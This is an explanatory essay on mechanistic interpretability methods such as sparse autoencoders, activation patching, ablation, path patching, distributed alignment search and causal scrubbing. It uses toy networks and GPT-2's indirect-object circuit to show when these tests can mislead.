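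Tests on artificial data, where researchers know the true directions, show that a sparse autoencoder's settings can greatly affect how many of those directions it recovers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment with 128 true directions. One type of autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them with 20 active latents per input, but only 23.4 per cent with 50. They treat accurate reconstruction and recovery of the true structure as separate results, and note that in some tests dictionaries for randomised networks score about as well on interpretability as those for trained networks.

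### One bit, two organisations

Even a perfect code for hidden states can mislead us about whether a network reuses a stored value. In network A, reporting and comparing both read z from h1, while in network B, reporting reads z from h1 and comparing reads a separate copy from h2. In ordinary runs, each network has two equally likely hidden states, so each state carries exactly one bit.

We can describe either network with a single code that serves both operations, or with a separate code for each operation.

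| | One shared code | Two separate codes |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Network B | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Both descriptions reproduce every ordinary hidden state and every answer. Anyone who chooses the shorter one will label both networks as shared, which is right for A but wrong for B. More data makes the wrong label for B look better supported, because after 1,000 states the wrong description is 1,000 bits shorter than the correct one.

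A code length depends only on which states occur and how often. In B, h1 and h2 always agree, so h2 adds nothing to a description of the data, although comparing depends on it. Only states in which h1 and h2 disagree would expose the difference, and B never produces them by itself.

An experimenter can flip h1 and h2 independently at random, then look for the shortest code that reproduces the answers. In A, both kinds of answer still depend on one bit, because nothing reads h2. In B, reporting depends on one random bit and comparing on another, so any code that reproduces both needs two bits. Comparing code lengths now gives the right result for both networks. Ordinary runs alone do not contain the evidence needed for this comparison, so the problem lies in the data rather than in description length as a measure. Trained networks can also be misclassified. Ma and colleagues use a prequential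 code to compare the four organisations, and they labelled one of the networks they had built to be local as shared.

### Short proofs

Other researchers compress the network's computation, including how later components use a state. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure an explanation of a network by how much it shortens a proof that the network performs well. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They devised 102 strategies for proving that a network's accuracy is at least some value, and estimated each proof's length from the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

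The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 2^47 operations and establishes the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of the network. These networks have a single attention head, which attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one and copies whatever it attends to.

Because the network consists of a few separable paths, Gross and colleagues could restrict the check to inputs with at most three different numbers. This cut the proof to about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer, and the proof still guaranteed 95.3 per cent accuracy. Proofs that relied on the full explanation took about 2^21 operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70.2 per cent.

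The guarantee weakens because the proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. An inaccurate explanation can therefore make the guarantee loose, but not false. Some of the proofs treat the head's attention scores as depending on a single direction. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks where this was more accurate.

A loose guarantee does not show that an explanation is wrong. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of a network's matrices separately, the small errors could in the worst case combine into one far larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. The networks were also very small and had no MLP blocks.

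*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But a proof that a network performs well need not show how the network is organised. We can use the fact that each operation reads a number equal to z to prove that both A and B always answer correctly, without checking whether the operations all read the same number.

### Splitting the weights into parts

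Parameter decomposition comes closer to the question of reuse, because it identifies which weights each answer depends on. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the approach and based it on minimum description length. The method splits a network's weights into parts and trains them to meet three conditions: they add up to the original weights, the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input, and each is as simple as possible. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three small networks with only small errors.

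The first version took a lot of computation, because every part was as large as the whole network, and it worked only within a narrow range of settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to rank-one parts, each of which belongs to one weight matrix and reads from one direction and writes to one direction. They count a part as unimportant on a given input to the extent that they can shrink it without changing the output. During training, they shrink the supposedly unimportant parts by random amounts and penalise any change in the output.

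The random shrinking guards against a set of parts that works as a lookup table. Such a set would have a separate part for each training input, tuned to reproduce the network's output on that input and marked unimportant on all others. Each input would then need only one part, and every output would be correct, but the parts would be unrelated to the network's mechanisms. The shrinking would leave several of these parts partly switched on, which would ruin the output, so the training procedure rejects them.

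*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. It also added an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts to shrink. The final decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token position. Increasing the number of available parts eightfold hardly changed the number in use, whereas transcoders, dictionaries that imitate what MLP blocks compute, used more entries whenever more were available. This is good evidence that the method avoids the splitting problem found in sparse autoencoders.

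The decomposition is still only approximate. The original model's prediction error was 2.71, and it rose to 2.84 when Bushnaq and colleagues shrank the unimportant parts at random and to 3.02 when they kept only the most important ones. The original model had reached these higher errors after 27 and 8 per cent of its training, respectively. The adversary found much worse cases, changing the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence with 20 steps of search and by 40.2 with 320. Some parts that look unnecessary therefore matter a great deal in combination, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict.

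The same idea gives two possible descriptions of network B. In the shared description, one rank-one part writes z into both h1 and h2, and every run needs it. In the local description, one part writes z into h1 and another writes it into h2, and each run needs only the part that its operation reads. A run needs one writing part under either description, so counting the parts in use cannot decide between them. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed signs of the same ambiguity in their language model, where some single parts seemed to serve two unrelated computations. Their 2026 method adds a penalty on parts that many inputs need. This small change to the definition of simplicity would favour the local description of B, provided that the estimate of importance takes the later request into account.

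### How the choice of code affects the answer

Every description length depends on how the data are encoded. At 7 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary description is 3.8 times shorter than the raw activations, but at 32 bits per number it is 8.1 times shorter. Similarly, the separate codes in networks A and B take two bits only if the sender encodes them independently. If the sender can use the first code to predict the second, the second needs no extra bits, and the shared and local descriptions tie at one bit. Which description is shorter then depends entirely on how many bits we assign to the descriptions themselves.

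That assignment amounts to a prior. If we give the shared hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2 and the local one 1/8, stating them takes 1 bit and 3 bits respectively. This 2-bit gap soon stops mattering when the hypotheses predict different data, because the difference in how well they predict grows with every observation. If they predict the same data, the gap remains however much data we collect, so our preference between them depends on the prior.

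The shortest description on a list of candidates can still be false if the list omits the true one. The majority-vote network, which stores (z, z, z, 0), also carries one bit in ordinary runs. A researcher who considers only two candidates, one shared code or two separate codes, will label it shared and miss the possibility that the information is distributed.

A defender of compression can accept all this and use compression only to rank hypotheses that have already passed other tests. Ma and colleagues partly do this by comparing lengths only among descriptions that predict the answers well enough. If the tests include interventions, flipping h1 alone rules out the shared description of B before anyone compares lengths. Ranking is still useful then, because a lookup table of every answer the network gave, with and without the flip, would also pass. Description length gives a principled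 reason to prefer the simpler account. Ayonrinde and colleagues add that models with shorter descriptions often generalise better.

This defence is sound up to a point, but preferring the shorter hypothesis is not evidence against the longer one. Flipping h1 cannot distinguish network A from the version in which the comparison step reads a later copy of h1. The description without the copy is shorter even when it is false. To find out whether the copy matters, a researcher has to alter the copy and leave h1 unchanged.

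## What do ablation and activation patching show?

Flipping h1 in network B makes its reports wrong but leaves its comparisons correct, which neither a probe nor a code length could have shown. Researchers alter trained networks mainly through ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and activation patching, which replaces part of the hidden state in one run with the same part from another run. Either can show that a component influences the output, but it is harder to show that the network relies on that component in ordinary runs.

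### A patching experiment, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model usually predicts "Mary". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one attention head matters for that prediction.

1. She runs the network on this sentence, the clean input, and saves the activations.
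2. She writes a corrupted input that differs only in the respect she is studying. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps the grammar and length but makes "John" the right answer.
3. She picks a site, such as the head's output at the last token.
4. She runs the corrupted input with the saved clean activations at that site. Later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
5. She measures the result. A common metric M is the logit difference. A logit is the network's score for a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is the logarithm of the odds between them.

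To compare sites, she rescales the result:

normalised effect = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted).

If M is 3 on the clean input, −3 on the corrupted input and 1.5 after the patch, the effect is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch left M unchanged from the corrupted run, and 1 means it fully restored M to its clean value. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible, and the ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close.

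The choice of corrupted input determines which components activation patching can detect. If a name comes next in both the original and corrupted sentences, a head that only encodes "a name comes next" has the same output on both, so patching it changes nothing, even if the network could not answer without it.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether the clean activations at a site are sufficient to restore the answer. The researcher can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run, which tests whether the clean activations are necessary to keep the answer. The results can differ. If either of two routes can produce the answer alone, restoring one route recovers the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't remove it. If the answer needs both routes, it is lost when one is corrupted and doesn't return when only one is restored.

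In the majority-vote network, patching any one of the three copies of z has no effect in either direction, while patching any two has the full effect in both. A researcher who patches one copy at a time would therefore conclude that none of them matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise interpreting necessity and sufficiency relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

A circuit is a subset of components said to carry out a behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) sets out the following four possible experiments on a whole circuit.

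| Input to the run | Activations to replace | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit's, with corrupted ones | Performance collapses |
| Corrupted | The circuit's, with clean ones | Performance returns |
| Clean | All others, with corrupted ones | Performance survives |
| Corrupted | All others, with clean ones | Performance stays poor |

Researchers use both the second and third experiments to measure a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full network's performance. In the second, they restore the circuit inside a corrupted run, so the clean signal can leave the circuit and reach the output through other components. The third is stricter because they corrupt everything outside the circuit, which means the clean signal can travel only through the circuit.

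### Ways to remove a component

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple, but the choice of zero is arbitrary because later components may depend on the component's average output, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation substitutes the average output over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on one other input, so it is activation patching used for removal.

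Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average retains the information that a name comes next but not which name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests for everything the network needs to answer, including whatever makes it output a name at all, while mean ablation tests only for what selects the name.

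Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation can change the result, using a tiny transformer that software had compiled from a known program. One of its connections supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input, so the connection is essential under zero ablation but irrelevant under resample ablation. Three automatic methods for finding circuits, all based on resampling, seemed to make mistakes when compared with the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead used the resampling circuit as the standard, and tested connections rather than whole components, all three matched it perfectly.

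Any of these replacements changes the input to every later component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the change to chosen paths. To measure a head's direct effect on a later component, separately from effects that pass through other heads, a researcher replaces the head's output only in that component's input and keeps the heads in between at their original outputs. Everything after the receiving component then runs normally.

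Testing thousands of components takes thousands of runs, so researchers often approximate the effect of a patch from a gradient:

effect ≈ (a_new − a_old) · ∂M/∂a,

where a is the component's activation and ∂M/∂a is the slope of the metric with respect to it. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all components. The approximation is good only if the metric changes almost linearly between the two activations. If a later component checks whether h1 is above 0.5, the slope is zero at both 0 and 1, although changing h1 from one to the other reverses the outcome.

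### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object, which is "Mary" in the example. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

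The researchers worked backwards from the output. Path patching each of the 144 attention heads showed that three heads in layers 9 and 10, counting from 0, contributed most directly to the right answer. They then looked for heads that influence where those three attend, and found four in layers 7 and 8. They searched in the same way for the heads that supply those four. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

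| Group | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
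| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Path patching showed which heads matter, but not what they do. The clock-time head that Quirke studied was also important, but it did not hold the operation it seemed to. Wang and colleagues therefore tested each role separately. If a name mover copies names, it should do so for any name it attends to. They took the hidden state at a name's position, applied the weights that determine what the head outputs, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in over 95 per cent of cases for each name mover, against less than 20 per cent for an average head.

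The researchers also tested what information the S-inhibition heads receive from the duplicate token and induction heads. They patched in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences that implied a different position for the first "John". This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So the signal concerns the position much more than the name. This is strong evidence about what the signal contains, because the two patches used the same heads and differed only in the information they altered. The evidence for how the heads produce the signal is weaker, since Wang and colleagues did not examine the relevant weights.

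If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, as their explanation holds, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

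### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. They left all the MLP blocks intact, and the model cannot do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer. The 87 per cent is therefore the performance of the circuit's 26 heads together with every MLP block in the network.

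A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful. The researchers therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads removed were random sets or whole groups. But a search for the worst sets found some with a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit does not describe.

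Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness score also depends heavily on details of the method. They reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then re-tested the indirect-object circuit in several ways:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though for connections the difference could have been chance.
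- Ablating at every token position, instead of sparing the circuit's heads only at their specified positions, lowered the score.
- Averaging over a larger set of three-name sentences raised it.

Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by its connections and token positions. The version of the test that matched this definition gave a median well above 100 per cent, meaning that the supposed circuit favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did.

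The score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging across prompts and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a perfect score of 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 300 per cent, which average 187.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues obtained much higher scores by dividing first. Individual prompts had scores as high as tens of thousands of per cent, so an average near 100 can hide large errors in both directions.

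The same problem arises with other circuits. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another, where 1 is a perfect match.

These results mean that a score like 87 per cent is uninformative unless the researchers also state which ablation and metric they used and how much the score varied across prompts. The results don't refute the tests of what individual heads do. Miller and colleagues recommend matching the method to the claim where there is a clear match, so that a circuit defined by connections is tested by ablating connections. Where there is no clear match, the researcher has to decide which task the circuit is supposed to perform.

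### Backup components and self-repair

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three assumptions behind activation patching that researchers rarely state. The metric must reflect the property of interest, the chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, and the patch must not activate pathways that are normally inactive.

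The assumption about pathways can fail, as it did for the name movers. They have the largest direct effect on the right answer, yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. The researchers called the eight most influential of these other heads backup name movers. Before the knockout, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers, and one attended to and copied the wrong name.

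This is self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour to compensate for damage. It differs from ordinary redundancy, as in the majority-vote network, where all three copies are always in use. Wang and colleagues suspect that self-repair results from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that backup behaviour can make patching miss components in large language models.

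A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused. Path patching can help because it holds other heads at their original outputs, so they cannot compensate. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way. Self-repair can also hide the reuse of a state. If two operations read the same state but only one has a backup, ablating the state damages only the other, and the state appears to be used by that operation alone.

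### States that the network never produces

A patch can also combine activations that never occur together. Suppose the hidden states for some class of input fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from a state at (r, 0) and the second from a state at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that exhaustive patching of this kind produces such states for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods on trained networks, and all three produced states outside the natural distribution.

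This can be harmless. If nothing reads the direction in which the state is unusual, the change has no effect. Grant and colleagues are more concerned about hidden pathways, which are inactive for all natural states but become active after a patch. In one of their examples, three units read a state of four numbers:

u1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

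The network outputs "A" if the units add up to more than zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. A researcher subtracts the average B state from the average A state and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

| State | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
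| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches produce the intended answer, but the first works only through u3, which is zero in every natural state, so its success is not evidence of how the network ordinarily recognises A. Mean ablation can also mislead, because it can put a network in a state that no input produces. Here, the mean of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network classifies as B.

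Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a training penalty to methods that search for directions to patch. The penalty grows as patched states depart from natural states in which the relevant variables have the same values. On a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched states more natural without making the patches less successful. The researchers stress that this only lowers the risk, since even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway. A patch that seems harmless in one context may change behaviour in another, and nobody can test all contexts. They recommend reporting how far patched states depart from natural ones and repeating the patch in varied contexts.

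### The subspace illusion

Patching a single direction carries a particular version of this risk. Let v be a direction of length one, h_target the state to alter and h_source the state to copy from. The patch changes the target's value along v to the source's value and leaves everything at right angles to v alone:

h_patched = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v.

Network C shows what can go wrong. Its hidden state is (z, z, 0, z). Like network B, it uses h1 to report z and h2 to compare z with a new bit. Both operations flip their answers if the absolute value of h3 is above 0.25, which never happens in an ordinary run. No part of the network uses h4.

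Take v = (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2. The source run has z = 1 and the state (1, 1, 0, 1), and the target run has z = 0 and the state (0, 0, 0, 0). Their values along v are 1/√2 and 0, so

h_patched = (0, 0, 0, 0) + (1/√2) · (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5).

Since h3 is now 0.5, both answers flip, exactly as if z had changed to 1. A patch in the other direction gives (1, 1, −0.5, 0.5), which also flips both. If the two runs have the same z, the patch does nothing. Each operation has its own copy of z, and neither copy changed, but a researcher who tested only v would get the intended answer every time and wrongly conclude that both operations read z from one shared direction.

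Patching h3 alone does nothing because it is 0 in both runs, and patching h4 alone does nothing because no later computation uses it. The direction v combines h4, which varies with z but has no effect on the output, with h3, which can affect the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues call directions like h4 causally disconnected and directions like h3 dormant.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The signal about the position of the repeated name passes from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers through the residual stream. Between them lies the MLP block of layer 8, which contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues searched this block with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patch produces the desired answers. They measured the fractional fall in the logit difference,

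1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it),

so that more than 100 per cent means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. For comparison, they ran the same search in the residual stream just after the block.

| What they patched | MLP block: fall (%) | Residual stream: fall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
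| The whole state at that site | −8 | 123.6 |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the entire block slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction keeps its effect in all three tests. It also closely resembles the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that the three name movers do not read it, because every direction there can be read by at least one later head.

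Makelov and colleagues argue that misleading directions are probably common. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity do not affect its output. They found an even stronger misleading direction after replacing one block's weights with random ones. They also found such directions when studying how a larger GPT-2 model recalls facts, which helps explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that does not seem to store it.

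### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They see the directions as facts about how information is distributed across a network's activations, and think interpretability methods should be able to find them.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions misclassifies genuine directions. In one of Makelov and colleagues' examples, a network turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. Both groups treat h3 as the genuine carrier of the signal. Patching h3 from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 changes the output to 5. But when Wu and colleagues remove the part of this direction that has no effect on the output, the patch raises the output only to 1.8,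 so the test classifies h3 as an illusion.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining piece of the direction shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 after rescaling, because with a single output number both directions leave the same piece behind. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect and the genuine one keeps 20 per cent. The test cannot separate the two directions either way, so the objection holds for this network. The objection matters less for GPT-2, where the test did separate the two sites and its results agreed with those from patching whole states.

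Wu and colleagues object first that the MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. The second objection is that, in the experiment on factual recall, the search trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer, and Wu and colleagues expect it not to generalise. This is a good reason to discount that experiment, but it does not affect the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and templates.

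Part of the dispute is about whether a patch should test how a network can be controlled or what it normally uses. In network C, the patch along v shows that both operations would respond if h3 changed, which could help someone control the network. But h3 never changes in ordinary runs, so the patch is not evidence that the network normally uses v. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where a position's whole state passes through one site, and confirming any direction by checking which components write to it and read from it.

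### Blocking a path

To test natural use more directly, a researcher can change the input and let the network alter its own state. Suppose she changes the input from x to x′, which changes the metric from M(x) to M(x′). She then runs x′ again but holds one state, s, at the value it had under x. This blocks any effect that passes through s. The share of the effect that disappears is

mediated fraction = [M(x′) − M(x′ with s held at its value under x)] / [M(x′) − M(x)].

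A fraction of 1 means the whole effect disappears when the path is blocked, and 0 means none of it does. The table gives the fractions for reporting and comparing when z changes from 0 to 1 and the new bit is 0.

| State held at its old value | Network A: report, compare | Network B: report, compare | Network C: report, compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| h2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
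| h3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| h4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Value along (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first four rows correctly show that A is shared and that B and C are local. The last row repeats the illusion. Holding C's value along v at 0 while z is 1 pushes h3 to −0.5, which flips both answers, so blocking a misleading direction is no safer than patching it. The researcher can expose the problem by splitting the direction. Patching along v while keeping h3 at 0 has no effect, so the patch acts entirely through h3, but the h3 row shows that ordinary changes in z never act through h3.

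The mediated fractions of different states need not add up to one. In the majority-vote network, each copy of z has a fraction of 0, while the three together have a fraction of 1. If a signal's only route passes through two states in sequence, each state has a fraction of 1. Self-repair can also lower the fraction for a state that the network normally uses.

To assess causal reuse, researchers have to compute the fraction separately for each consumer. In network B, the fraction for h1 averages 0.5 over the two operations. It would also average 0.5 in a network where both operations take half their signal from h1, although that network is organised quite differently. The same caution applies when researchers ablate one task's circuit and measure the damage to another task.

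## When does a match with an algorithm count as evidence?

A patch shows the effect of changing one site. A researcher with a whole algorithm in mind can run a stricter test, because the algorithm implies what should happen when any of its variables is changed. If the network's answers match the algorithm's under all such changes, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description with the same causes and effects. The strength of this evidence depends on how freely the researcher could match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network.

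### Swapping values in both

The test has four steps.

1. State an algorithm that solves the task and has at least one intermediate variable.
2. Map each variable to a part of the network. This mapping is the alignment.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it takes on the source. Run the network on the base too, and patch in the corresponding part from its run on the source.
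4. Check whether the two answers agree, and repeat with many pairs.

The patch in step 3 is an interchange intervention, and the share of agreements is the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). For n swaps of a variable V that the alignment maps to a part P,

IIA = (1/n) · Σ [network's answer to b_i with P from s_i = algorithm's answer to b_i with V from s_i],

where b_i is the base, s_i is the source, and the bracket counts 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't.

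Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a network that receives two bits, p and q, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. The algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then checks both. The network computes

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose we align p with h1 and q with h2. Take the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. Giving the algorithm the source's p makes both bits 1, so it answers "true". Giving the network the source's h1, which is 0.60, leaves the base's h2 at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network answers "false".

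This is the only disagreement among the 16 possible pairs, so the IIA is 94 per cent even though the alignment is wrong. Swapping nothing would score 75 per cent, because the source's p doesn't change the right answer in most pairs. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without the score for swapping nothing on the same pairs.

### Letting gradient descent find the alignment

In this network, h1 and h2 are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. The sum 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 equals p, and swapping the state's value along that direction gives the right answer for every pair. The network therefore matches the algorithm, but along directions that combine both neurons rather than in single neurons.

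Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, looks for such directions automatically. The researcher freezes the network and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable. A rotation R turns the hidden state into new coordinates, the swap replaces some of them, and the inverse rotation turns the result back:

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m)·R·h_base + m·R·h_source],

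where m is a list with 1 for each coordinate to swap and 0 for the rest. The network continues from h_new. Gradient descent then adjusts R to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to swap, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small networks trained on a puzzle from psychology. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) are both equal or both unequal. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the search reached an IIA of 100 per cent for an algorithm that computes both equalities and then compares them. Guessing gives about 50 per cent, and a brute-force search for the best alignment with groups of neurons reached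 60. An algorithm that only stores the first object and leaves the rest to the final step also solves the puzzle, but its IIA stayed near 50. The method could therefore tell two correct algorithms apart. However, these accuracies were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation, which is a weakness.

The search can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic. On held-out problems, the swap produced the exact answer implied by the changed carry 1.6 per cent of the time in one version of the model and 12.5 per cent in another. This shows that linear maps do not automatically yield a high IIA. The model may still have a carry variable, since the search covered only certain sites and linear maps.

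Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because an IIA of 80 per cent could mean that the algorithm fits every input imperfectly or that it fits most inputs perfectly and the rest not at all. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) presents a way to separate these cases. It swaps activations between every pair of sampled inputs, in both directions, and groups the inputs among which swaps succeed, so the researcher can tell which inputs the algorithm applies to.

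### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention is meant to change the answer in a predicted way. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by an AI safety organisation, takes the opposite approach and makes every change that should leave the behaviour alone. The researcher writes down which parts of the network compute which variables, and a program works backwards from the output:

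- If a part supposedly computes some variable, the program replaces its activations with those from another random input on which the variable has the same value. It then does the same to whatever feeds that part.
- If a part supposedly doesn't matter, the program takes its activations from any random input.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still perform well when everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant is scrambled. The researchers tested this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They first claimed only that three attention heads pass the results of the relevant checks to the output, and the network kept 93 per cent of its performance. When they added claims about how those heads get their information, the figure fell to 72 per cent, so some of the details were wrong or incomplete. A network that continues repeated text kept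 35 per cent of its performance under a simple hypothesis and 86 per cent under a version that let information through more paths.

The second result needs care because allowing more paths means scrambling less. A hypothesis that everything matters would score 100 per cent and explain nothing, so a score is informative only alongside a measure of how much the hypothesis rules out.

Redwood Research also describes false hypotheses that can pass the test. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a part detects. A hypothesis that omits components that suppress a behaviour, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, can seem to explain all of the performance because scrambling those components stops the suppression.

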